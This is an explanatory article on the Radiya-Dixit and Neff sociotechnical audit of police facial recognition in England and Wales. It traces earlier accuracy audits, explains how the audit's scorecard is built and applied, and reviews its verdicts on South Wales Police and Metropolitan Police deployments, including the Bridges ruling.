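# The Radiya-Dixit and Neff audit of police facial recognition as a model for sociotechnical AI auditing

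## From testing facial recognition software to auditing its use

The Radiya-Dixit and Neff audit is a method for judging how far a police force's use of facial recognition meets ethical and legal standards for England and Wales. Someone outside the force answers a list of scored questions about one deployment, meaning one force's use of the technology in a given place and period. Evani Radiya-Dixit developed the method at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which published it as a report in October 2022. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) presented it in a research paper, *A Sociotechnical Audit*, the following June. They had used it to audit three British police deployments, all of which failed.

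At the launch, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), Radiya-Dixit asked how ethical and lawful police use of facial recognition is. "Lawful" means complying with the law of England and Wales, for instance by carrying out an adequate human rights assessment. "Ethical" covers matters the law leaves open, such as whether a force consults local people and whether anyone is held accountable when the technology harms someone. The software's accuracy is one of several things the audit examines.

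An algorithm audit assesses an algorithmic system against stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable. The best-known audits of facial software had measured how often it made mistakes and on whom. Radiya-Dixit and Neff shifted the emphasis with what they call a sociotechnical audit, which judges the technology together with the people, rules and institutions involved in its use.

### How the police identify a face

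Identification starts with a picture of a person whose name the police want to know. Software converts the face into a string of numbers, does the same for every face on a watchlist (the set of known faces that the police have loaded), and scores how similar the first face is to each of the others. If a score passes the match threshold, which the operator chooses, the software reports a possible match. Somebody then has to compare the two pictures and decide what to do.

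In live facial recognition, cameras film people walking past and software immediately checks each face against a watchlist. If it finds a possible match, it alerts nearby officers, who may stop the person. British police forces scan millions of faces a year this way, according to Computer Weekly, and maintain that a human always makes the final decision about whether to approach someone.

In retrospective facial recognition, the police take a stored image after the event, perhaps a still from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and search it against a database of known faces. With mobile phone facial recognition, an officer photographs a person through an app and submits the picture immediately. Both kinds of search return a list of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, describes two settings that affect the list: how many of the top matches to return,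 and how similar a face must be to appear.

The operator sets the threshold for a match. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, and it can change which groups those innocent people come from. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police, it found no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but differences appeared below that. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) adds that the force ran its ten trials from 2016 to 2019 at 0.55, a setting at which the system would have performed worse for Black people than for white people. This inference assumes that the software behaved the same way in the trials as in the later tests, which is plausible but hard to check now.

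The length of the watchlist also affects the rate of false alerts. Let *p* be the chance of a false match in any single comparison and *N* the number of faces on the list. A passer-by who is not on the list is compared with all *N* faces, so if the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alert is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for very small *p* is close to *N* × *p*. The figures in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* fit this. The same software had a false-alert rate of 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 images and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000.

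A police force can multiply the number of people it wrongly flags without changing the software. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that where and how much the police use live facial recognition can disproportionately burden marginalised communities, even if the technology itself is unbiased. A single error rate from a laboratory reflects very little of these effects.

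### Measuring the errors

Auditors began with error rates because they could measure them from outside the companies. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for classifying faces as male or female. They first looked at the photograph collections that developers used for testing and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. They therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face a skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

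Buolamwini and Gebru then broke the results down by skin type and gender together. IBM's software classified 87.9% of all the faces correctly, but it was wrong about 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Differences between the photographs might have explained these gaps, since portraits from some African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting. But the gaps remained when Buolamwini and Gebru reran the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and showed people of both skin groups.

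*Gender Shades* tested software that classifies gender, which left open whether the same pattern would appear in software that identifies people. In some systems it does. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes National Physical Laboratory results for police software that show a false-positive rate of 5.5% for Black subjects, with 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Corsight test found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity, so results for one system at one setting may not hold for other systems or settings.

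Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether naming the companies had any effect, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. (The first author is Inioluwa Deborah Raji, whose later papers make up much of this history.) The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each product got wrong.

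| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Publicity was probably a large part of the reason, but the comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether they were improving at the same pace from a worse start. The new versions may also have done better on this set of portraits than they would on other faces.

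IBM and the outside auditors also disagreed about which answers to count. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors measured. It had included only the answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence, while the auditors had included every answer. The result of even this simple test depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose, and a company has an obvious interest in choosing it.

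### What an accuracy test leaves out

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and three others raise five ethical concerns about this kind of audit, using their own work on a new benchmark of celebrity photographs as a case study. One is that a company that knows which groups and which task the auditors checked can fix its product for those groups and that task alone. Another is that an auditor who looks only at outcomes may pass a product whose maker gathered its data badly.

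Improving representation can also conflict with privacy, because testing or training software on faces that existing collections neglect requires collecting those faces. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures that Flickr users had uploaded under Creative Commons licences. Those users had no way to consent to being included in a facial recognition dataset, so the audit had helped prompt a new harm. This mattered more because, as *Saving Face* notes, Amazon was selling its services to police departments.

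*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) focuses on internal audits, which an organisation's own staff carry out. External auditors are independent of the organisation and so freer of its interests, but they usually see only the software's outputs, because companies guard training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. They also tend to start after the product has reached the public and done harm. Internal auditors can examine everything, and can do so early enough for the company to abandon the product.

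Most of the paper's authors worked at Google. Their framework, SMACTR, takes its name from five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for, which ethical principles apply to it and what social harm it might do.
2. Mapping: they work out who is involved in building it and interview them.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that an audit needs, including records of the training data and of the model's intended use.
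4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree a plan for reducing the risks, or recommend against launch.

Accuracy is a small part of this scheme. Raji and colleagues compare an AI system to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting the river. Ordinary quality control would pass the plant, so they argue that ethical compliance needs a separate evaluation with a different goal. They also argue that organisations are more likely to respect an audit's result if it properly follows an established method, but that yes/no checklists encourage box-ticking. They advise asking people to describe what they do. Both points apply to any questionnaire audit, including Radiya-Dixit's.

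Internal audits have a clear weakness because the auditors are paid by the company they are auditing and report mainly to coworkers. Raji and colleagues present internal auditing as a complement to outside scrutiny, one that would produce documents for outsiders to examine.

### Who does the auditing

Two papers from 2022 took up the outsiders' position. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini presented *Who Audits the Auditors?* that June at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Audits had become popular, but the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded, said they "remain poorly defined". A company could announce that it had passed an audit without anyone being able to tell what that meant. The three researchers catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed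 ten industry leaders. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings disclosed. They also recommended telling people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them, giving those most likely to be harmed a direct part in the audit, and introducing a formal check on the auditors themselves.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs differ a great deal. It concluded that more audits are unlikely to bring accountability unless somebody settles who may audit, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad result.

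Computer scientists were already looking beyond error rates before Radiya-Dixit and Neff's audit. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should extend to consent and redress, which they left outside their study, and they cited evidence that American police were more likely to stop African Americans and run their faces through a search. Raji's papers then moved from the software to the company, and from the company to the institutions around it. Radiya-Dixit and Neff share this concern with accountability. They write that audits already help to hold people accountable, but that much work remains to bring in the ethics and legality of how people use algorithms. None of the earlier works described here had assessed a particular police force's conduct against the law.

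The term "sociotechnical audit" can cause confusion, because a second one came out in 2023. *Sociotechnical Audits*, by Michelle Lam and colleagues, uses the term for an experiment on both an algorithm and its users. The researchers recruited 244 paid volunteers and recorded the advertisements that appeared in their web browsers for a week. In the second week, they paired the volunteers at random and showed each person the advertisements meant for their partner. Throughout, they tracked clicks and asked people whether the advertisements interested them. Targeted advertisements performed better, but within a week people had begun to get used to their partners' advertisements, which suggests that some of the apparent effectiveness of targeting comes from repetition.

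The "social" part of that study is how users react. In a police deployment, the users are the officers, and the people whose faces pass the camera never agreed to take part. An experimenter could hardly swap the officers' watchlists for a week to test the effect. Radiya-Dixit and Neff examine institutions, asking, for example, what law a police force works under and who oversees it.

### From Stanford to Cambridge

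Radiya-Dixit first approached facial recognition through the question of accuracy. She earned a degree in computer science at Stanford and had worked on machine learning projects at Nvidia and Google, according to *Evani Radiya-Dixit*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. In 2020 she contributed to a Stanford white paper on testing facial recognition in the settings where people use it, and served as a rapporteur at the workshop that led to the paper.

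Ho, Black and colleagues wrote the white paper *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) because American legislators kept demanding accuracy tests without explaining how to run them. A vendor may develop its software on clear, well-lit photographs, with specialists operating it. A police department may then run it on body-camera video and have officers with no technical training interpret the results. The white paper calls the difference in data "domain shift" and the difference in how people use the software's output in their decisions "institutional shift". Because of institutional shift, two departments with identical software can get different results.

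They limited their scope to measurement, leaving out privacy, consent, transparency and biased use, because they thought people would agree more readily about measurement than about values. But they also explained why measurement could not settle the argument. Poor accuracy increases the harm from misidentification, while high accuracy heightens concerns about surveillance and free expression. For example, someone who objects to the police identifying people at a protest would still object if the software were accurate.

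At Cambridge, Radiya-Dixit studied much of what the white paper had set aside. She spent a year there as a visiting fellow on a Rotary Foundation scholarship, supervised by Neff, director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. By the report's launch on 27 October 2022, she was also studying for a master's degree in sociology at Stanford, which she has since completed, according to her Tech Policy Press biography. The report's catalogue entry lists the centre as author, but *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) credits Radiya-Dixit with developing the audit, and states that it covers live, retrospective and mobile phone use. Its four-part scorecard assesses legal compliance, the reliability of the technology, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight.

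The 2023 paper, which Neff co-authored, appeared at FAccT a year after *Who Audits the Auditors?* was published there. It presents the same audit and three cases to researchers who might want to build their own audits. It adds lessons on how to fit an audit to its context, what an audit can reveal when an organisation publishes little, and how audits shift power and lead to accountability.

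## How to build and carry out the audit

Before writing any questions, anyone building an audit like this one has to decide which technology to examine, who uses it, and whose law applies. Radiya-Dixit chose facial recognition that police forces in England and Wales use to identify people. In the launch transcript from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, she explains that existing guidance and impact assessments were often too broad to fit a specific technology. Many also dealt only with the law, and they were often written for the police. An outsider using a narrower tool can ask who sits on a force's ethics committee, while one using a general AI checklist might ask only whether there is "governance".

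The auditor then picks one deployment, because police forces work differently and a verdict on one is weak evidence about another. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, noted such differences between recent live deployments in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

### Collecting the standards

No single Act governs police facial recognition in England and Wales, so the auditor has to assemble the standards from many sources. Radiya-Dixit used legislation, court rulings, academic research, recommendations from the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), and the government's algorithmic transparency standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. Regulators' guidance helps because it turns general duties into steps a force can take. For example, the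 Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Facing the camera* advises forces on meeting their obligations under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 when they combine public cameras with facial recognition. Neff said at the launch that much of the year's work had gone into understanding which principles should apply and then applying them.

More than 30 people from academia, government, civil society and police organisations gave feedback on the audit. When someone at the launch asked what the police might find missing, Radiya-Dixit said that policing priorities and risks to the public were important to consider, and that she hoped to hear more from police organisations. Too little police input is a gap to watch for, because nobody can judge whether an intrusion is proportionate without knowing what the police expect to gain from it.

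The standards also bind the police to different degrees. A force that breaches the Equality Act can lose in court, while one that ignores a researcher's advice about consulting residents may have broken no law. Radiya-Dixit put both kinds of standard in one scorecard because she thought that some important principles go beyond the law. Combining them can mislead when somebody summarises the result. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's press release, *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022), says only that the deployments "may have infringed upon privacy rights". ITPro's headline, *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*, omits the "may", although the courts had ruled against only one of the three deployments. An auditor could make this misreading less likely by noting beside each question whether it rests on a statute,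 a ruling, official guidance or research, and by reporting the legal and ethical results separately.

### The four parts of the scorecard

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy recommends its *Audit Scorecard* (2022) to regulators, civil society groups and researchers. Radiya-Dixit divided the scorecard's questions into four parts and said the questions were not exhaustive.

The first part covers compliance with the law. Under the Human Rights Act, the auditor asks whether the force has carried out an adequate human rights assessment. Scanning people's faces interferes with their privacy. The European Convention on Human Rights allows this only if the police have a legitimate aim, they act in accordance with the law, and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, as the campaign group Privacy International (2026) explained in a response to a government consultation.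 A force that can add almost anyone to its watchlist will struggle to show that scanning a whole crowd was necessary. Nour Haider, a legal officer at Privacy International, suggested asking where the faces on the list come from, including whether they are only of people with convictions or of anyone the police have arrested, and whether the police could use health service records. Under the Data Protection Act, the auditor asks whether the force follows the Act's principles, such as keeping personal data no longer than it needs to. The worked example below covers the Equality Act.

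The second part covers technical reliability: how accurate the software is, whether it performs worse on some groups, and whether police follow sound practices when they run it. An auditor should check that the police use the same match threshold on the street as in the test.

The third part concerns human decisions. Auditors check whether an officer properly reviews a possible match before anyone acts on it, what training officers get, and whether a person the police stop by mistake can complain and obtain a remedy. The centre calls proper review a reliable "human in the loop". The word "reliable" matters because a force can truthfully state that an officer checks every alert even if the officer nearly always agrees with the software.

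The fourth part of the audit covers expertise and oversight. The auditor asks, among other things, whether an independent ethics committee regularly reviews the deployment, whether its members include experts in human rights and data protection, and whether the force consulted the public and civil society, especially the communities most affected, before the deployment began. Radiya-Dixit also checked whether people with disabilities and people who read other languages could use the force's documents, since residents can hardly comment on a policy they cannot read. Fraser Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner at the time of the launch, wanted ethics bodies to have a "so-what capability", meaning the power to intervene or halt a deployment. Whether the committee has this power would be a good question to add, because a committee may meet every month and still be unable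 to stop a deployment.

### From a legal duty to a score

The public sector equality duty is an example of how an auditor turns a law into a score. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. An auditor cannot score "due regard" directly, so the first step is to look up how the courts have interpreted it. The judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the successful appeal against South Wales Police, lists principles for meeting the duty. A public body must carry out the duty rigorously and with an open mind, not as a box-ticking exercise. It cannot delegate the duty, which continues over time, and it must acquire any relevant information it lacks.

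Under these principles, a force cannot simply rely on the software company's assurances, and it cannot plead ignorance. Sampson had heard companies say that their technology was so complicated that even they could not explain it. Goulding (2021), a solicitor at Liberty, the civil liberties group that represented Bridges, points out in the slides *Bridges v South Wales Police* that a lack of evidence does not discharge the duty. The Law Gazette reported that the judges wanted forces to satisfy themselves that they had done what they reasonably could to keep racial and gender bias out of the software.

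The duty is also narrower than it may sound. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, a barrister's note on the ruling, records the court's view that it concerns process rather than outcome. After rigorous consideration, the public body decides how much weight to give each factor. A force might therefore find a difference in error rates, think hard about it, go ahead and still comply. "Is the software free of bias?" is a fair question for the second part of the scorecard, but it is the wrong one for this duty. Two better ones, worded here only as an illustration, would be:

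1. Before the deployment, did the force test for differences in error rates by race and sex, at the settings it planned to use?
2. Did the force publish the test?

The auditor then makes a list of documents to look for:

- the equality impact assessment, in which the force records how the deployment may affect different groups
- the test report, including the match threshold and the number of people tested in each group
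- technical documents that identify the software version, in case the force updated it after the test
- minutes of any ethics committee that discussed the results
- figures on the race and sex of the people whom officers stopped or arrested after an alert.

Some of these will be on the force's website. The auditor can request the rest under freedom of information law, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch did to obtain Essex Police's equality impact assessment. The force had written that it had "carefully considered issues regarding bias", but according to Computer Weekly, the document was inconsistent and its methodology poor. An auditor who only checked that an assessment existed would have missed these problems.

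The evidence then leads to a judgement on each question:

| What the auditor finds | Did the force test for bias? | Did it publish the test? |
|---|---|---|
| A full report, at the settings in use | Yes | Yes |
| A statement that the force ran a test, but no report | Unverified | No |
| No trace of a test, even after a formal request | Probably not | No |

The middle row describes the Metropolitan Police's trials, which the force evaluated internally without publishing the results. That makes the second question easy to score. The first is harder because a thorough secret test might have satisfied the equality duty and a careless one would not, and an outsider cannot tell which the force ran. Goudie quotes two reasons the court gave for caring about process: it tends to produce better decisions, and it helps make public authorities accountable to the public. A secret test can serve only the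 first. The auditor can fairly mark the force down for secrecy, but calling the secrecy itself a breach of the equality duty would go too far.

If "unverified" counts as a fail, forces that tested carefully but disclosed little get the same score as forces that never tested. If it does not, a force with bad results can score better by hiding them. The second problem seems worse, because the force holds the evidence and can clear up the doubt whenever it likes. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat this as a question of whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing an algorithm, and welcome the guidance in *Bridges* on public bodies' duty to identify discrimination. A reasonable compromise is to withhold credit on the first question and state the reason next to the score.

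An audit score can change later if new documents are published. In December 2025 the government published a National Physical Laboratory evaluation of the face-search tool on the Police National Database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, complained that the tool's failings had been known for some time but not disclosed to the affected communities. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* adds that the department had bought a replacement algorithm and had it independently tested, and that police chiefs had updated their equality assessments. An outside auditor could now check whether those assessments address the evaluation's findings.

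The speakers at the launch disagreed about how hard the audit should be to pass. Radiya-Dixit thought a deployment could pass in principle, but doubted that current practice came close. Sampson replied that some uses had to be able to pass, or the scorecard would be a list of unattainable ideals. Haider argued instead that if the police were so unlikely to meet every condition on such a long list, they should use the technology only in narrow settings, such as comparing two faces inside a police station. Sampson's objection has some force, because if every deployment failed, the overall verdict would not distinguish a careful police force from a reckless one. Scores on individual questions could still show the difference, which is a reason to publish them alongside the verdict.

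### Lessons for other auditors

The four lessons that Radiya-Dixit and Neff draw for other auditors concern power, context, transparency and accountability.

An external audit shifts power because an outsider chooses the questions. When the Information Commissioner's Office audited South Wales and Gwent Police, it agreed the scope with both forces beforehand, as Computer Weekly reported. This approach has advantages. According to Local Government Lawyer, five forces accepted all 107 of the regulator's recommendations at least in part. An external auditor who doesn't need a force's agreement can raise matters the force would prefer to leave out, but has to work with whatever is public. Biometric Update's *'Minimum ethical and legal standards' urged for UK facial recognition* quotes a passage from Radiya-Dixit's 151-page report in which she judges an ethics body's membership from "the available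 meeting notes". The Metropolitan Police told ITPro that it would have welcomed a chance to show the researchers its latest data. Sending the force a draft for factual corrections would address much of this complaint with little loss of independence.

Radiya-Dixit meant outsiders to carry out the audit, but she also encouraged the police to go through the questions themselves when deciding whether to adopt facial recognition.

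A fixed list of questions makes gaps in disclosure easy to see. Few people would notice that a force had never published arrest figures by race unless they looked for them. Requests for documents often fail, though. Haider described how the Department for Work and Pensions refuses to explain its algorithms on the grounds that disclosure would hamper crime prevention or reveal trade secrets. An auditor who records each request and the reason for each refusal can still report those.

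Accountability is the hardest of the four, because an outside auditor cannot order a force to do anything. Radiya-Dixit said at the launch that "transparency does not equate to accountability". The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy suggests using the audit to gather evidence for strategic litigation, court cases that campaigners bring to change policy. That is another reason to keep the legal findings separate, since a judge will want to know which law the force broke.

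### Adapting the audit to other countries

Radiya-Dixit named three things to change before using the scorecard abroad, including the law and the structure of policing. Local legislation has to replace the British Acts. British policing is fairly decentralised and forces often have local ethics committees, so the scorecard includes questions about whether those committees are independent. In a country with one national force, the auditor would have to find out who, if anyone, provides independent ethical oversight.

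The third is the history and culture of policing. In Britain, officers are more likely to stop and search Black people, so race is an obvious thing to check. Radiya-Dixit suggested that religion or caste might matter more in India. This could change the audit's method as well as its wording. Laboratory tests can compare error rates by skin colour, but discrimination by caste would probably show up in whom the police put on the watchlist and where they send the cameras.

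Auditors can instead base their questions on rules that many countries share. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, asks whether police use of facial recognition complies with international human rights law. Such questions need less rewriting for each country, but they cannot include national details like Britain's equality duty, which made the worked example precise enough to score.

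The scorecard will soon need adapting in the UK too. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the government announced plans for a statutory framework covering facial recognition and a new independent body with powers to enforce standards. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed questions they leave open, including how to measure necessity and proportionality and what meaningful oversight will look like in practice. The government has yet to introduce the bill in Parliament, so auditors must still use the existing mix of laws and guidance. Once the bill passes, they will have to rewrite the scorecard's questions on legal compliance and oversight, and some current good practice may become a legal requirement.

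## What the audit found in three police deployments

Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to two trials by South Wales Police and one by the Metropolitan Police, and all three failed it. A court had already ruled one of the trials unlawful, but she had no such ruling for the other two.

### South Wales Police's live trials

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. The most detailed account is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge brought by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. The force mounted cameras on vans and poles at large public events and scanned as many people as it could, perhaps 500,000 in all, the great majority of whom were of no interest to the police.

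Bridges believed that the cameras had filmed him twice, first on 21 December 2017 in Queen Street, a busy shopping area. The police were looking for 382 people wanted on warrants, 536 suspects, and one person suspected of a serious crime. The software reported ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests.

The second time was on 27 March 2018, when Bridges joined a protest outside an arms fair. In earlier years, protesters had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls, so the police had some reason to worry. One of their watchlists held six people they had arrested at the previous year's fair. The software correctly identified one of them, a woman convicted of making a false bomb report, and the police took no action.

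Radiya-Dixit objected to using facial recognition at a peaceful protest because it interferes with freedom of assembly. She also objected that South Wales Police's watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The arms fair list may be a small example, since the judges mention convictions for only five of the six people.

Her other criticisms concern the force's arrangements for oversight and consultation. According to the passage of her report that Biometric Update quotes, the ethics body overseeing the trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection, and the force did not ask the public or civil society for feedback beforehand. The force did publicise the cameras by posting on social media, putting up large notices and handing out cards, and the lower court praised its "significant public engagement", but these measures informed residents without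 asking whether they wanted the cameras.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy also found no clear redress for people harmed in any of the three deployments. In Bridges's case, the police could not check whether they had scanned him, because the software protected privacy by immediately deleting the facial data of anyone who did not match. They accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons", but someone without Liberty's lawyers could not count on the same treatment. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner of the day could have done little for such a person, because the office could encourage police forces to follow the national camera code but could not enforce it.

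### What the Court of Appeal decided

Bridges lost in the Divisional Court in September 2019. He appealed on five grounds and won on three in August 2020. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called this "a narrow victory".

| Ground of appeal | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law" | Succeeded | Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where |
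| The interference was disproportionate | Failed | The effect on Bridges, and on each person in his position, was negligible |
| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | The force had wrongly assumed that its use respected the right to privacy |
| The lower court should have ruled on the force's policy for sensitive data | Failed | The lower court could reasonably leave the force to revise the policy under new guidance |
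| The force had not met the public sector equality duty | Succeeded | The force had not properly investigated whether the software might be biased |

By then everyone agreed that the police had the power to use the technology, but they disagreed about its limits. One of the force's documents allowed officers to add people to a watchlist "where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. The documents also described the kinds of event the force had attended but did not specify where it could use the technology. The judges thought published local policies could have been enough, without a new Act of Parliament, if they had restricted officers' choices. The force could therefore fix this problem by rewriting its rules.

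The proportionality ruling is a problem for Radiya-Dixit's finding that the deployments may not have been "necessary in a democratic society", because that test depends largely on proportionality. Bridges's lawyers wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, but the judges answered that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. Opponents of mass surveillance would dispute this, since thousands of people may behave differently in a crowd they know the police are scanning, even if each scan has little effect on any one of them. The judges were considering two particular days, and they allowed that counting everyone might be right in a challenge to a general policy. Their ruling therefore counts against calling the deployments on those days disproportionate, but the proportionality of the force's practice as a whole is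 still open to argument.

The judges never decided whether the police had violated the right to protest. Bridges had originally claimed a breach of the rights to free expression and assembly, but he did not pursue it. When his lawyers raised those rights again while criticising the impact assessment, the judges held that the point fell outside the appeal. An auditor can reasonably list the deployment at the arms fair as a risk to the right to protest, but cannot cite *Bridges* as proof that the police violated it.

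In *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, Tomlinson (2020) reports that the police force breached its equality duty, though nobody had alleged in court that the software was biased. Anil Jain, an expert witness, had said only that the force would find it hard to confirm whether the software was biased without knowing what data the developers had trained it on. The lower court was reassured by the lack of firm evidence of bias and by the officer who checked each match. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments because the duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss, and because officers can also misidentify strangers.

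Several of the audit's standards go further than what Bridges won in court. He did not need to show that the ethics body lacked independent experts, or that people with disabilities could not read the force's documents. The audit's standard on consultation is closer to what the law requires, because the judges noted that a public body without information about equality will often have to consult the groups affected.

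### The Metropolitan Police's live trials

The Metropolitan Police ran ten live trials between August 2016 and February 2019. One was at a Black Caribbean festival in 2017. Radiya-Dixit said at the launch that the police stopped many innocent people there after the system misidentified them.

Her main criticism was that outsiders could not check for discrimination. In the extract published by ITPro, she wrote that the force had released some demographic results but had not recorded the demographics of the people officers approached, searched or arrested. Those figures matter because police can discriminate even with perfectly accurate software, in ways that error rates would not reveal. They might put a disproportionate number of Black people on the watchlist, or act on an alert about a Black man and ignore a similar one about a white man.

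The force could still publish its internal bias test. But if officers never recorded the race and sex of the people they stopped, a freedom of information request cannot recover the figures, and nobody can now establish whether those trials led to racial profiling.

*Bridges* does not make these trials unlawful. Some of the weaknesses the judges identified were in national rules, which also applied in London. But the judges also examined South Wales Police's local policies and stressed that the appeal concerned only that force's area. A judge would have had to read the Metropolitan Police's policies before deciding whether they left officers too much discretion.

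The Metropolitan Police told ITPro that it had held the trials to learn before launching the technology in January 2020, and that by then it had put documents on its website about the legal, data protection and equality issues. Learning is a fair reason to hold trials, but it does not explain why the force kept its bias test private.

### South Wales Police's phone app trial

The third deployment ran from December 2021 to March 2022. Thompson (2021), in *Two forces trial mobile app for real-time facial recognition*, reported that 70 officers from South Wales Police and Gwent Police would use the app at first. They hoped to identify wanted people who gave false names and to clear up cases of mistaken identity without a trip to the police station.

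An officer had to stop someone before taking the photograph, and the force's procedures set out acceptable reasons for a stop. The app therefore did not scan passers-by, the practice Bridges had complained about. Any unfairness in whom officers chose to stop would also affect whose faces they searched.

Radiya-Dixit's strongest objection was to the database. ITPro reports that she found South Wales Police had included custody photographs without clear limits on how serious the offence had to be. She also found that the force was unlawfully keeping pictures of people who had been arrested but never convicted. The app's accuracy does not answer this objection, because reliable recognition leaves a person worse off if the police should have deleted their photograph.

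In Biometric Update's *South Wales Police claim success with facial recognition app trial*, Inspector Andrew Hedley described the trial's results as positive and praised the app for saving officers' time and helping to identify vulnerable and missing people. He may well be right, but Radiya-Dixit was judging whether the force had adequate rules and oversight for the app, not whether it helped officers.

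This trial is the best of the three for judging whether the police had learned from their mistakes, because it started sixteen months after *Bridges*. By then, according to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*, the government had amended the national camera code to reflect the judgment, and the force had changed its own policies. But *Bridges* dealt only with live facial recognition, so the force could have followed it and still had poor rules for the app.

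### What an accuracy test adds

The National Physical Laboratory published a test of both forces' software in April 2023, about five months after the audit's launch, covering live, retrospective and phone use (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). *Facial recognition policing*, Dadge's commentary for the campaign group StopWatch, reports that in retrospective and phone searches, the software found the right person 100% of the time when that person was in the database, with no significant difference by gender or ethnicity. The figure for live use was 89%, so about one in nine people on a watchlist might walk past unrecognised.

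Those percentages leave out the people the software wrongly flags, who are the ones at risk of a mistaken stop. The threshold matters for them because the differences between groups in live use appeared only at thresholds below 0.6.

Supporters and critics of the police drew different conclusions from this. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) put "no risk of bias" in its headline and reported that the force would resume live use. Big Brother Watch (2023) responded that the test had confirmed significant race and sex biases, which the police could reduce by choosing the right settings. The summary in the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* is more careful than ITV's headline. It reports that the differences are not statistically significant at some settings.

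Finding no statistically significant difference between groups does not establish that there is no risk, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a test on two equally large groups produced only six false alerts, four in one group and two in the other. Even if the software treated both groups identically, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. A low error rate means fewer people are wrongly flagged, but it also makes a modest difference between groups hard to detect.

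The audit had criticised the Metropolitan Police for publishing no test of bias, but an auditor working from public documents could not find out what such a test might have shown. The laboratory's test provides a plausible answer because the force had run its early trials at a threshold of 0.55, as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy pointed out.

The centre welcomed the improvement in accuracy but complained that the research came only after many deployments. The timing matters legally as well as ethically, because a public body must fulfil the equality duty before and while it considers a policy. A good result in 2023 therefore could not make up for a failure to investigate in 2017, though it could help the police justify their later actions.

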